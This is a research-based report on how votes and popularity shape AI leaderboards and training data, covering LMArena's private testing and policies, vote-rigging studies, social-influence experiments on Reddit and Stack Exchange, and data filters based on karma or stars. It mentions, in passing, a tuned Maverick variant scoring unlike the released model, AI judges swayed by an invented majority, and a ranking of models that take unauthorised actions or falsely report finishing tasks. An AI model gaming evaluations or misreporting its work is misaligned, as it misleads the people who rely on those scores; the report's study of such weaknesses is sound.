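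The simulation uses extreme differences between tasks, so it shows how the error can occur but not how large it is on Arena. But visitors' requests have changed over time, and the share of non-English prompts has grown. A retired model that was good at Russian or Chinese could no longer benefit from that growth.

### What the rules say now

In its reply, LMArena accepted some of the criticism. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena promised to label the model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. According to its *Chatbot Arena Policy* from mid-2025, the site would publish a list of retired models from 15 June and every vote used for the public ranking from 1 July, so that outsiders could reproduce the ranking.

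The April 2026 policy keeps the public list of retired models but not the promise to publish every vote. It also extends the rule on fresh votes to any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, however many variants the developer tried. Arena now marks these models as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough, or whether the test votes still count afterwards.

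Other rules address the Maverick problem. A developer that wants a public score before releasing a model must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must make the model available to everyone within two weeks of the score. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until Arena has retested it. These rules would have stopped Meta from using the experimental version's score for the downloadable one, but they don't prevent a company from releasing a model tuned to please Arena's voters.

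Singh and colleagues' most urgent recommendation was for Arena to permanently publish the score of every variant it tests. They also proposed a public limit, such as three private variants at a time for each company. The April 2026 policy contains neither rule. Developers can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before testing ends. Arena says this benefits the community, because companies already compare many versions internally and Arena gives the public a say in which ones they release.

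Choosing between model variants may also have become easier. In July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*, Arena introduced AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. If developers use AutoEvals to choose between variants, they can compare many more than live voting allows. Fresh votes on the chosen variant would still remove any advantage that came from luck, but a larger pool makes it easier to find a variant that happens to suit voters' tastes.

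### Who pays for the ranking

Arena began selling evaluations months after the data in Singh and colleagues' audit ended, so those sales can't explain the patterns they found. The audit also provides no evidence that any company has bought a higher rank.

Arena earns more when developers test more, so it has a financial reason to keep private testing unlimited. A limit of three variants at a time would restrict what it could sell.

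Sacra argues that Arena's business depends on neutrality, because its evaluations would lose their value if AI labs thought the rankings were for sale. This gives Arena a good reason not to sell places in the ranking. But the labs have less reason to object to unlimited testing if all of them can use it. People who only read the ranking don't pay Arena, and they have more to lose from unlimited testing than the labs do.

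Arena's claim to independence has become more important as the company has expanded. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena used its October funding announcement to argue that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use. It has also introduced a ranking of models by whether they take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. Investors in the funding round included the venture arms of Salesforce and Dell, which both sell AI products. Publishing the number and scores of each company's private variants would let outsiders partly check this independence.

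### Votes cast in bad faith

Outsiders can also move the ranking by voting dishonestly. Singh and colleagues didn't investigate this because they lacked the raw data, but other researchers have estimated how many false votes it would take.

In an offline simulation of Arena, Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking if the site had no effective defences (*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, 2025). Min and colleagues worked with about 1.7 million past votes and found that adding a few hundred false ones could improve a chosen model's rank (*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, 2025). Zhao, Rush and Goyal estimated that models could move by up to five places if 10% of votes were careless or malicious (*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, 2024).

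A small number of false votes can change a model's rank. Suppose a model has 10,000 votes and wins half of its battles against equally rated opponents. If the opponents' scores stay the same, about 200 false wins would raise its score by 7 points, the gap between first and second place in November 2026. About 800 would raise it by 26 points, the gap between first and tenth. A model with 80,000 votes would need eight times as many false wins for the same gains.

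The three studies show that the ranking was vulnerable, but not that anyone has rigged a position on the live site. Arena has added defences, some of which were already in place during the research. Singh and colleagues describe checks for bots, limits on votes from one network address, and screening for malicious users. Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena's developers and concluded that such measures make an attack substantially more expensive.

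Singh and colleagues also point out that LMArena told developers when it would begin testing their models and which aliases it would use. This could help anyone at a developer who wanted to favour the company's own model, and these checks may not cover that weakness.

Stricter defences would also affect honest voters. In Chen and colleagues' vote log, a small share of network addresses accounts for many of the votes, so a tight limit on votes per address could discard many sincere ones, including those from coworkers who share an office network. Requiring a login could put off casual visitors. Screening out voters whose choices look abnormal can remove cheats, but also people with unusual needs or expertise.

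## Randomised experiments on seeing what others chose

A dishonest vote changes a total by one, but it may also change how later visitors vote if they can see the total. Arena hides each vote from other voters. Reddit and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, display running totals and usually list high-scoring items first. Both supply text for training language models, so it matters whether their totals reflect voters' own opinions of a post or the influence of earlier votes.

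### Why the votes have to be random

If a comment gets 10 upvotes in its first hour and 100 more by evening, later readers may have liked it for the same reasons early readers did, or they may have upvoted it because it already had 10 votes. The site's records would look the same either way. Other patterns in Reddit's votes are also ambiguous. Tran and Ostendorf (2016), in *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception*, found that threads written in a community's usual style tended to have more karma. Voters may reward the style, or people who know a community well enough to write in its style may also post better material.

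Random assignment separates the effect of earlier votes from the effect of quality. If a coin toss decides which comments start with an extra vote, the comments with and without it are equally good on average. Any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, must come from the extra vote.

### Eight copies of a music market

The best-known experiment of this kind is Music Lab. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. The site randomly assigned a fifth of visitors to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the rest to eight "worlds". Visitors in each world also saw a download count for each song, which started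 at zero and included only downloads from that world.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. In the grid version, every visitor saw the songs in a random arrangement, so the download count was the only sign of popularity. In the ranked version, visitors to the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top.

Visible popularity made success more unequal. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them. In both versions, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Inequality was higher in the ranked version than in the grid version.

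Success also became harder to predict. In the grid version, the average song had only about 17 downloads in each world, so some differences between worlds would arise by chance. Salganik and colleagues therefore split the independent group at random into halves about the size of a world and compared each song's share of downloads in the two halves. The shares differed more between worlds than between halves. Even someone with perfect knowledge of the songs and the audience could not have predicted exactly which songs would do well in a given world.

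The comparison between the two versions is less reliable than the comparisons within each one, because the researchers did not assign people to versions at random. Women made up 36% of participants in the grid version and 74% in the ranked version. The ranked version also gave popular songs both a better position on the page and a visible count, so its results combine the two effects.

### How far quality limited success

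The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs varied most in their share of downloads, while songs of middling quality varied most in rank.

"Quality" here means a song's share of downloads in the independent group, which is itself a kind of popularity. Music Lab can therefore show how far visible counts moved people away from what they would have chosen alone, but not whether those choices would have been good. Popularity among people choosing alone is a reasonable measure of quality for songs, which are a matter of taste, but it would be a poor one for answers about tax law.

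Seeing other people's views can also do harm when a question has a right answer. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, describe an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which people saw one another's guesses. The guesses became much more alike and people became more confident in them, even though the guesses were still far from the correct answer. Condorcet's theorem assumes independent judgments, and these guesses were no longer independent.

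Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, used the Music Lab data to model each download as two decisions, whether to try a song and whether to download it after listening. Their results suggest that the download counts affected only the first decision. A popular song could still pull ahead, because more listeners meant more chances of a download.

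### A false ranking

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts later reversed the songs' popularity ranking, so that newcomers saw the least popular song presented as the most popular. The experiment had 12,207 participants, and most songs moved towards their false positions. But the market as a whole did not settle into the reversed order, partly because the best songs eventually recovered.

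*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* suggests that recoveries like this happen because some people resist the crowd and choose what is best, and their choices give later people a reason to do the same.

Whether this works depends on how the other people use the ranking. Suppose a bad song has 90% of the downloads and a good one has 10%. In each group of newcomers, 40% judge for themselves and pick the good song, while 60% follow the crowd. If the followers all pick the current leader, the good song gets 40% of new downloads and never catches up. If they choose each song in proportion to its past downloads, the good song gets 46% of new downloads at first, and its share keeps rising until it takes the lead. A site that puts the leader at the top of the page pushes people towards simply picking the leader.

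### One random vote on a comment

Music Lab changed what people saw across a whole market. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor made a much smaller change in an experiment published in the journal Science in 2013. They worked for five months with an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* reports that they randomly gave 4,049 new comments an upvote and 1,942 a downvote, and left 95,290 alone.

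The next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than an untouched comment, according to MIT News. The increase is relative, so if 5% of viewers would normally have upvoted a comment, 6.6% would do so after the false upvote. Viewers did not compensate by downvoting these comments more often, according to a passage of the paper quoted in *Meta*, a forum post about karma.

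The final scores of upvoted comments were 25% higher on average. The 101,281 comments received 308,515 later ratings, or about three each, so a 25% gain was less than one extra vote for an average comment. The effect mattered more for very high scores, which upvoted comments were 30% more likely to reach.

Comments given a false downvote, however, ended with scores that did not differ significantly from those of untouched comments, according to the review *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*. These comments attracted more downvotes from people who copied the false vote, but an even larger number of upvotes from people who corrected it.

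The upvote effect also depended on the subject. It appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news, and the experiment did not establish why.

Visible votes could raise a score by changing people's opinions or by attracting people who were already inclined to upvote. Taylor (2013) writes in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the team could distinguish the two because it observed the same users repeatedly. False upvotes and false downvotes both drew more people into voting, but there was little sign that they drew different kinds of people. Groups of users upvoted a larger share of the time after a false upvote, so Taylor concludes that changed opinions were at least part of the cause.

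### Random votes on Reddit

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar test on Reddit. Every two minutes from September 2013 to January 2014, a program picked a new post and a new comment and randomly upvoted them, downvoted them or left them alone. Four days later it recorded the scores, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. Their table of groups lists 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, although the paper elsewhere gives 128,316 comments.

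| One random vote | Change in average final score |
|---|---|
| Upvote on a post | +11.0% |
| Downvote on a post | −5.2% |
| Upvote on a comment | No significant change |
| Downvote on a comment | −37.4% |

A few very high scores dominate these averages, so Glenski and Weninger also used tests that compare the whole range of scores. By those tests, an upvote did raise comment scores slightly. An upvote also made a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000, while a downvote made a comment 46.6% less likely to reach that score.

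Users of the site in the 2013 experiment made up for the false downvotes, but Reddit users did not, probably because the two sites order comments differently. The 2013 site sorted comments by time, so a downvoted comment stayed where people could see it and correct its score. Reddit sorts them largely by votes and by default shows only the top 200 in a thread, so a downvoted comment may drop out of view before anyone can upvote it. Users of the 2013 site could also have friends there, and Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, told MIT News that friends seemed to be correcting the downvotes.

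Glenski and Weninger think the gain for posts came mostly from visibility. An upvote moves a post up the page, where more people see it, and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. Later voters may therefore have raised the score without being influenced by it. At least half of the posts finished with a score of 2 or less, so a single early vote could decide whether a link passes a karma filter set at a few points.

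Asking voters about their motives would probably not have revealed any of this. In a survey that Glenski and Weninger describe, Reddit users said other people's votes had little effect on their own.

### Order and scores on Stack Exchange

If visibility is the main cause, an item's position on the page should matter more than the number beside it. Burghardt and colleagues tested this by asking paid workers to choose the best of either two or eight answers to each of ten questions from a Stack Exchange forum for people learning English. One group saw the answers in random order without scores. The other saw invented scores, with the highest-scoring answer first, and believed that the scores showed how many people had chosen each answer.

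With invented scores, the top half of the list received 58% of the choices when there were two answers and 68% when there were eight. After the researchers accounted for position, a higher score made no significant difference. The design could not fully separate the effects of score and position, because answers with higher scores were always nearer the top. But in early results from a version where scores were unrelated to position, scores alone also had very little effect.

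A change on the real site also suggests that an answer gets more votes when it is listed first. In August 2009, Stack Exchange stopped listing tied answers from oldest to newest and began listing them in random order. Burghardt and colleagues compared votes for the older of two tied answers before and after the change. On pages with about 15 answers, the older one received about 45% of the pair's votes when it always came first and 35% when the order was random. Since the random order put it first half the time, it presumably received about 25% when it came second.

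The effect of order is therefore large enough to make votes a poor measure of small differences in quality. But content still mattered. When Burghardt and colleagues averaged over positions, workers tended to favour the same answers whether they saw two or eight. The researchers suggest that sites hide the scores and shuffle new answers for each visitor, then rank the answers by the resulting votes. Once a site has identified the good answers, visitors' habit of choosing from the top becomes useful, because those answers are listed first.

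*Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) tried to separate the effect of early votes from that of position without an experiment, using the order in which answers arrived as a substitute for random assignment. An answer that arrives second instead of fifth has more time to collect early votes and reach a high position, but its arrival order should not otherwise affect how people vote later. Compared with this method's estimates, ordinary regression overstates the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and understates the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9. The estimates would be wrong if people who answer quickly also write better answers. The study could adjust for this only partly, using answerers' reputation on the site.

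These results seem to conflict with the grid version of Music Lab, where counts made a difference even though the songs were in random order. One explanation is that a worker can skim two answers in a minute, but few people would want to play all 48 songs, so listeners had more use for a shortcut. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), an observational study of 250 Stack Exchange communities, found that voters there also seemed to rely more on simple rules of thumb as the number of answers grew.

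### When showing popular items helps

Ranking by popularity can also improve what people read and write. In 2016 Facebook randomly changed the default order of comments on large public pages for 25.9 million people. Under some posts they saw comments ranked by likes and other feedback, and under others the most recent first. *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square* (2017) reports that the comments they saw had an average predicted quality of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 when ranked by feedback, compared with 0.20 when the most recent came first.

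The quality scores came from a program trained on professional raters' judgments of whether a comment added to the conversation, so they were more independent of the likes than Music Lab's measure was. Part of the gain was easy to achieve, because feedback pushed down the many recent comments that consisted only of a friend's name, which people type to alert the friend to a post.

People also wrote better comments under the feedback ranking, with each comment 50% more likely to count as high quality. The number of comments hardly changed, and quality improved both among people who had previously written good comments and among those who had written poor ones. The researchers suggest that seeing good comments taught people what was expected.

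This is good evidence that popular items affect what people produce next, though the effect depends on what is popular. People on these pages tended to like comments that added something to the discussion. If they had tended to like insults, the same process might have spread insults.

These experiments used songs, comments and answers that predate modern chatbots. They make it plausible that a like count beside an AI-generated image would lead more people to look at it, and perhaps to make something similar. They can't show how large either effect would be, especially in a gallery where people can judge an image at a glance.

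### Telling an AI judge what most people think

Developers also collect votes from language models by using them as judges, and researchers can easily tell these models about a majority that doesn't exist. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023), models compared pairs of answers after reading a sentence such as "85% believe that System Star is better".

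Koo and colleagues counted a judge as influenced if it chose the answer that the sentence favoured, and set 25% as the rate to expect from random choices. This makes the results hard to interpret. If the sentence favoured the better answer half the time, a consistent judge that ignored the sentence would still choose the favoured answer half the time. The researchers also gave a false majority to human raters comparing AI answers, but they scored this test the same way, so it has the same weakness.

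A later benchmark by Ye and colleagues, *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), uses a similar sentence. Its prompt tells the judge to disregard the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants, but doesn't tell it to disregard the majority.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used this benchmark to test newer models. They took 439 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and told the judge that 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of people believed the worse one was better. They also sent each original prompt twice, because a model may change its verdict even when the prompt is the same. Subtracting these random changes leaves the changes caused by the false majority.

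| AI judge | Verdicts changed by the false majority, per 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 |

Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 changes per 100. By this rule, the false majority biased none of the five 2026 language models they tested, but it biased five of eight typed decision models, which give a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Typed decision models cost far less to run, so developers may use them for many more judgements.

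An effect too small to meet that rule can still matter in a close contest. If two models are equally good and a false majority moves 6 verdicts in 100 towards one of them, that model wins 56–44, a lead of about 42 points on Arena's scale.

If 90% of independent readers really preferred an answer, an unsure judge would be right to treat that as some evidence in its favour. But the judge's opinion would then no longer be independent of theirs. A developer who shows an AI judge the crowd's verdict and then cites the judge's agreement as confirmation is counting the same votes twice.

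### What blind voting prevents

Arena's ordinary battles already follow much of the advice from Stack Exchange. Unlike karma, they hide totals and ranks from voters, so an early lead can't influence later votes, and they correct for the effect of showing a response on the left.

Blind voting has no such effect outside the battle, where the public leaderboard resembles the list in Music Lab's ranked version. Evidence from other markets suggests such lists influence choices. Glenski and Weninger cite a study by Sorensen, who used books mistakenly left off the New York Times bestseller list to estimate how much a place on it increased sales. They also cite an experiment in which Hanson and Putler inflated the download counts of randomly chosen software and found that people downloaded those programs more.

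If chatbots work the same way, a high rank will bring a model more users, more feedback and more training data, even if its lead was partly luck. The extra use could also make its style familiar, and models of the feedback loop include the case where people come to prefer what they are used to.

Familiarity can also make the voting less blind. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may recognise its usual phrases, its headings or the way it refuses requests. Arena's filter for conversations in which visitors try to reveal a model's identity can't catch this, because the visitor doesn't need to ask which model it is.

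Suppose one voter in ten recognises the leading model and, knowing its reputation, chooses it 60% of the time over an equally good rival. The other nine split their votes evenly. The leader then wins 51% of the battles and gains about 7 points, which can separate first place from second. Arena could find out how often voters recognise a model by asking some of them to guess the models before it shows the names.

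## Training runs on data chosen by popularity

Developers have also used Reddit votes to help choose the text that language models learn from. In 2019 OpenAI built WebText, the training set for its model GPT-2, from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma. Reddit starts each post with one upvote from its author, so a post needed only two more to qualify.

GPT-3, released a year later, needed far more text than that. OpenAI took much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and trained a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) to favour pages that resembled WebText, Wikipedia and books. A page could now be chosen without any votes of its own if it resembled Wikipedia, books or the pages that Reddit users had upvoted.

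Other developers still count votes directly. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open collection of 3 trillion tokens, about 3% of them from Reddit. The team removed comments shorter than 500 characters and those with less than 3 karma, reasoning that low-scoring comments are more likely to sit deep inside a thread or to provoke emotional arguments. But depth is a poor guide to quality, since a careful reply ten levels down may get few votes only because few people scroll that far. Soldaini and colleagues based the rule on earlier research about Reddit, not on a training run of their own.

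Dolma filters ordinary web pages with rules unrelated to popularity, such as removing paragraphs that don't end in punctuation. Many newer datasets use classifiers. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) names three prominent examples: FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and Nemotron-CC. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model rated web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model was then trained to imitate the ratings. Unlike that process, DCLM's uses votes.

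### Code from projects with stars

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, users can star a project, and some developers had treated stars as a sign of good code. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *SantaCoder* by training 1.1-billion-parameter models on Python, Java and JavaScript code. They trained one model on the full dataset and another only on projects with at least 5 stars, for 118 billion tokens each.

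The researchers gave each model short programming problems and ran its answers against hidden tests. They measured pass@100, an estimate of how often at least one of 100 attempts at a problem passes. The stars filter lowered pass@100 by 3 to 6 percentage points in all three languages. They also removed one line from a working program and checked whether the model could restore the line exactly, a task called fill-in-the-middle.

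| Language | All code | Code from projects with 5 or more stars | Lines restored after training on all code | Lines restored after training on starred code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 75.6 GB | 26.6 GB | 42% | 37% |
| Java | 110 GB | 35.8 GB | 64% | 54% |
| JavaScript | 82.7 GB | 20.8 GB | 61% | 57% |

Ben Allal and colleagues report a fall of 5 to 11 points on this second task, but the rounded figures above differ by 4 to 10 points.

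The filter removed more than 60% of the data, so the model may have done worse because it had less to learn from. If a token of code averages three or four characters, the starred code comes to between 21 and 28 billion tokens. The training run would then have gone through it four to six times, compared with once or twice for the full dataset, and models usually learn less from repeated text than from new text.

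Ben Allal and colleagues argue that repetition can't fully explain the lower scores of the model trained on starred code, because the models' scores on a set of Python problems separated early in training. By the estimate above, that model would not have repeated any text until about a fifth of the way through the run. If the gap opened before then, repetition didn't cause it, and the starred code must have been less useful for these problems. The argument is reasonable, but training a model on a random third of the full dataset would have tested it more directly.

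The researchers' other filters were based on the code itself. Removing more near-duplicate files raised pass@100 by 1 to 4 points. Removing files that had almost no comments, or were almost entirely comments, also helped slightly on most tests. The researchers used both filters for their final model and left out the one based on stars.

Programmers star GitHub projects for reasons other than good code, too. For *What's in a GitHub Star?*, Borges and Valente (2018) emailed people who had recently starred one of 5,000 popular projects to ask why. Respondents could give more than one reason. Of the 791 who replied, 52.5% said they liked the project, 51.1% wanted to find it again later and 36.7% had used it. One had starred a project because it looked nice, and another because they wanted to try it some day.

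Stars can also attract more stars. In the same survey, 73% of respondents said they considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. Borges and Valente warn that choosing projects by stars may favour those with active marketing over those with good engineering. A star applies to a whole project, so a filter based on stars keeps every file in a popular project, including carelessly written ones, and discards good files from projects with few stars. More than 40% of the files in the SantaCoder dataset came from projects with no stars.

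Developers still used stars to filter code after this result. For Dolma's code, Soldaini and colleagues added a set of rules to an earlier set, including one that removed projects with few or no stars. Models trained on code filtered with both sets did better than models trained on code filtered with the earlier set alone. But the added rules also removed web pages containing little code and files with too few or too many comments, so the comparison doesn't show whether the stars rule helped, hurt or made no difference.

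### Popular websites did worse than a random mix

To compare filters fairly, researchers have to keep the rest of the training process fixed. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) provides a test in which researchers choose text from the same large pool, train a model of a set size on a set number of tokens with the same code, and evaluate it on the same tasks. The main result is the Core score, an average over 22 tests of language, knowledge and reasoning, where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is every answer correct.

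In one comparison, models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on about 29 billion tokens. All the filters started from pages that had already passed basic clean-up rules.

| How the researchers chose pages | Core score |
|---|---|
| Basic clean-up only | 27.5 |
| Top 20% by PageRank | 26.1 |
| A language model's verdict on whether the page is suitable for training | 28.6 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, judged by how well a small model predicts the text | 29.0 |
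| Classifier trained on top-voted Reddit answers and synthetic instructions | 30.2 |

PageRank, the method behind Google's original search engine, measures a site's popularity by how many other sites link to it, giving more weight to links from sites that are themselves well linked. When Li and colleagues kept only the top fifth by PageRank as training data, the model's score fell by 1.4 points. They had expected well-linked sites to have better text.

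They also trained a separate model on each fifth of the pages, from the most linked sites to the least linked. The five models scored 26.1, 27.3, 26.6, 26.3 and 27.1. A model trained on a random sample from all five groups scored higher, at 27.8. If links were a good measure of quality, the most linked fifth should have beaten the mix. This suggests breadth matters too, since pages from obscure sites may cover things that famous sites don't.

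Some of these gaps are small, and Li and colleagues say they couldn't study the variation between training runs thoroughly. The random mix's half-point lead over the second fifth could therefore be luck. The PageRank scores were also for whole websites, so an unread page on a famous site counted as popular. Counting links to each page might have worked better.

### What the best classifier learned from

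The winning classifier was trained on 400,000 examples. Half were random web pages, used as examples of ordinary text. The other half were examples of good text. Of these, 100,000 came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly AI-written instructions and answers, and the rest came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of complicated subjects.

Li and colleagues paired each Reddit question with its highest-scoring answer, choosing the longest if there was a tie. They used only threads with at least three comments, a question score of at least 0 and a best answer score of at least 5. The classifier then scored every page in the pool, most of which had nothing to do with Reddit, by its words and pairs of neighbouring words.

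In a second comparison, the researchers changed the examples of good text and kept the 10% of pages that each classifier scored highest. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens. MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge, has four options per question, so guessing gives a score of about 25%.

| Examples of good text | Core score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Top-voted Reddit answers and synthetic instructions | 41.0 | 29.2% |
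| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4% |
| Wikipedia, karma-selected web pages and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Karma-selected web pages | 34.7 | 25.0% |

The karma-selected pages came from OpenWebText2, an open dataset modelled on WebText. The classifier trained on these pages did 6.3 points worse than the one trained on Reddit answers and instructions, and 3.6 points worse than using no classifier.

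The winning filter also worked at a larger scale. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the data it selected, plus extra code and mathematics, scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much computing power to train.

### Why this doesn't isolate karma

Three of these four classifiers learned at least partly from text that Reddit users had upvoted, and those three ranked first, second and last by Core score. The classifiers' training examples also differed in many ways besides how people had voted.

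Half of the winning classifier's good examples were synthetic instructions, which had no karma. Both the instructions and the Reddit examples pair a request with a direct response. The classifier may have learned to pick out clear explanations, which are probably useful training for a model that must answer test questions. It might have learned this just as well from random answers on the same forum as from the top-voted ones.

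The comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on the Reddit answers alone, so it doesn't measure how much they contributed. To measure the value of the votes, researchers could train one classifier on the top-voted answers to a set of questions and another on randomly chosen answers to the same questions. Any consistent difference between the resulting models would come from choosing answers by karma.

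The last-place result for the karma-selected pages doesn't prove that karma is harmful, because the classifier trained on Wikipedia, which doesn't use karma, did almost as badly. Both filters may have failed because they kept only the tenth of the pool that most resembled one kind of writing. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if a model trained on upvoted pages themselves, because it tested pages that resembled them.

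The Core score may favour the winner too, because many of its tests consist of questions with short answers. Li and colleagues checked whether the filter had let in more of the test questions. They removed text that overlapped with MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from the pages and trained another model. Its scores on those tests did not fall. This makes leaked questions an unlikely explanation, but a model could still score higher on the tests because it had read a lot of text in their format.

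### Experts couldn't spot the most useful pages

Li and colleagues asked 16 AI graduate students and professors to label 499 random documents as good or bad for training. The instructions listed the skills the model would need and gave a noodle recipe as an example of a good document and a radio show's publicity page as an example of a bad one. Three people labelled each document, and all three agreed on 281.

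The researchers then checked how well various filters matched these labels. They measured the chance that a filter scores a random good document above a random bad one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The filter that prompted a language model to judge documents did best, at about 82%. The simple word-based classifiers that produced the best and worst models both scored about 73%, although those models differed greatly in quality.

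The filter that agreed most with the experts produced a model with a Core score of about 28.5, while several word-based classifiers produced models that scored above 31. Across all the filters, agreement with the experts did not predict the Core score. Li and colleagues suggest that people may choose documents that are individually good but too similar to one another.

This is indirect evidence about human judgement, since 499 documents are far too few to train a model on. The experts were also choosing training data, while Reddit voters upvote links for other reasons, such as finding them funny. But if people who know what the text is for can't reliably tell which pages will help, there is little reason to expect that voters can.

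### Whose writing the filters favour

A filter can raise a model's test scores and still remove the writing of particular groups. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues recreated GPT-3's filter and ran it on articles from US high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. Its scores didn't match other measures of quality, such as whether a news source was factually reliable or whether a book had won a literary prize.

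Votes only partly explain this, because the filter also learned from Wikipedia and books. But one group's preferences can spread through a filter to other people's writing. Reddit users voted on links, and the classifier applied what it had learned from those links to the writing of students who may never have posted there. Soldaini and colleagues cite this work when they object to the term "quality filter", because such filters depend on a view of what good writing is.

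Newer classifiers that don't use votes also respond to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on its scale of 0 to 5, and the average scores from the other two rose by about 0.4. At the usual cut-off of 3, between 5% and 7% of the documents went from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier.

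The researchers found the effect in all 26 subject areas they tested. The classifier also scored some subjects much higher than others, with science near the top, so a fixed cut-off keeps a larger share of the documents on those subjects. Part of the problem seems to come from the language model whose ratings the classifier imitates. When students rated 100 documents by the same instructions, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. But the researchers had chosen documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the typical gap may be smaller.

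Some of the rewritten documents may have been better for teaching, because clear organisation helps a reader. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also didn't train a model on the documents, so they can't show that including them in training data does any harm. Style also affects votes on Arena, and their experiment shows that replacing votes with an AI's ratings doesn't remove its influence.

### A small group casts most of the votes

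Reddit's vote totals give the most weight to the people who vote most often. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) analysed nearly 2 million votes from users who had made their voting history public. The most active 10% of these users cast 86% of the votes. The figure may not hold for Reddit as a whole, because few people publish their votes, the researchers picked 18 forums, and more than half of the votes came from one about politics.

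An item's vote total only weakly predicted what any one person thought of it. He and colleagues built a test set with equal numbers of upvotes and downvotes, so random guessing would be right half the time. Predicting that each person would vote with the majority was right 66% of the time, and a model that also learned from each person's past votes was right 82%.

They also used this model to predict how different groups would vote on the same mixture of political posts. The predicted votes of a random group of users had a correlation of 0.88 with those of regular voters from a liberal forum, but almost exactly zero with those of regular voters from a conservative forum. A karma filter applied to these posts would therefore select mostly for the liberal group's taste, even though nobody designed it to.

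### Comparing answers and filtering the web

Votes are more informative for comparing answers to the same question than for comparing web pages, which may have completely different audiences. Answers to the same question have roughly the same readers, who want roughly the same thing. If one answer gets 30 upvotes and another gets 10, readers probably liked the first one better, although early votes and a higher place on the page could also have helped it.

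Suppose that across the web, the share of readers who upvote an item typically varies by a factor of 2 between items, while audience size varies by a factor of 10, independently of that share. The correlation between upvotes and the share who upvoted, both measured on a logarithmic scale, is then about 0.29. If the items are instead answers to one question and their audiences vary by a factor of 1.4, the correlation rises to about 0.90. Readers judge equally well in both cases, but upvote counts across the web mostly reflect audience size.

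A cut-off also treats a lack of votes as a sign of low quality. Taking the best answer to each question keeps something from every thread, including those about unpopular subjects, whereas requiring 3 karma removes subjects that too few people are interested in. DataComp-LM combined the two methods for its Reddit answers, taking the top answer from each thread but skipping threads where that answer scored less than 5.

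Choosing billions of pages to train a language model also differs from choosing the single best answer, because the value of each page depends on what the others already cover. Another page about a famous film may add almost nothing, however many people upvoted it. A repair manual for an old water pump could be the only page that explains how to replace the seal, even if it never appeared on Reddit.

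## Experiments that train models to win approval

Besides filtering training text by popularity, researchers can turn votes into preference labels, which mark the examples a reward model learns from as "better" or "worse". Reddit and Stack Exchange don't ask users to compare two answers, so researchers have to infer the comparisons from vote totals.

### From upvotes to labels

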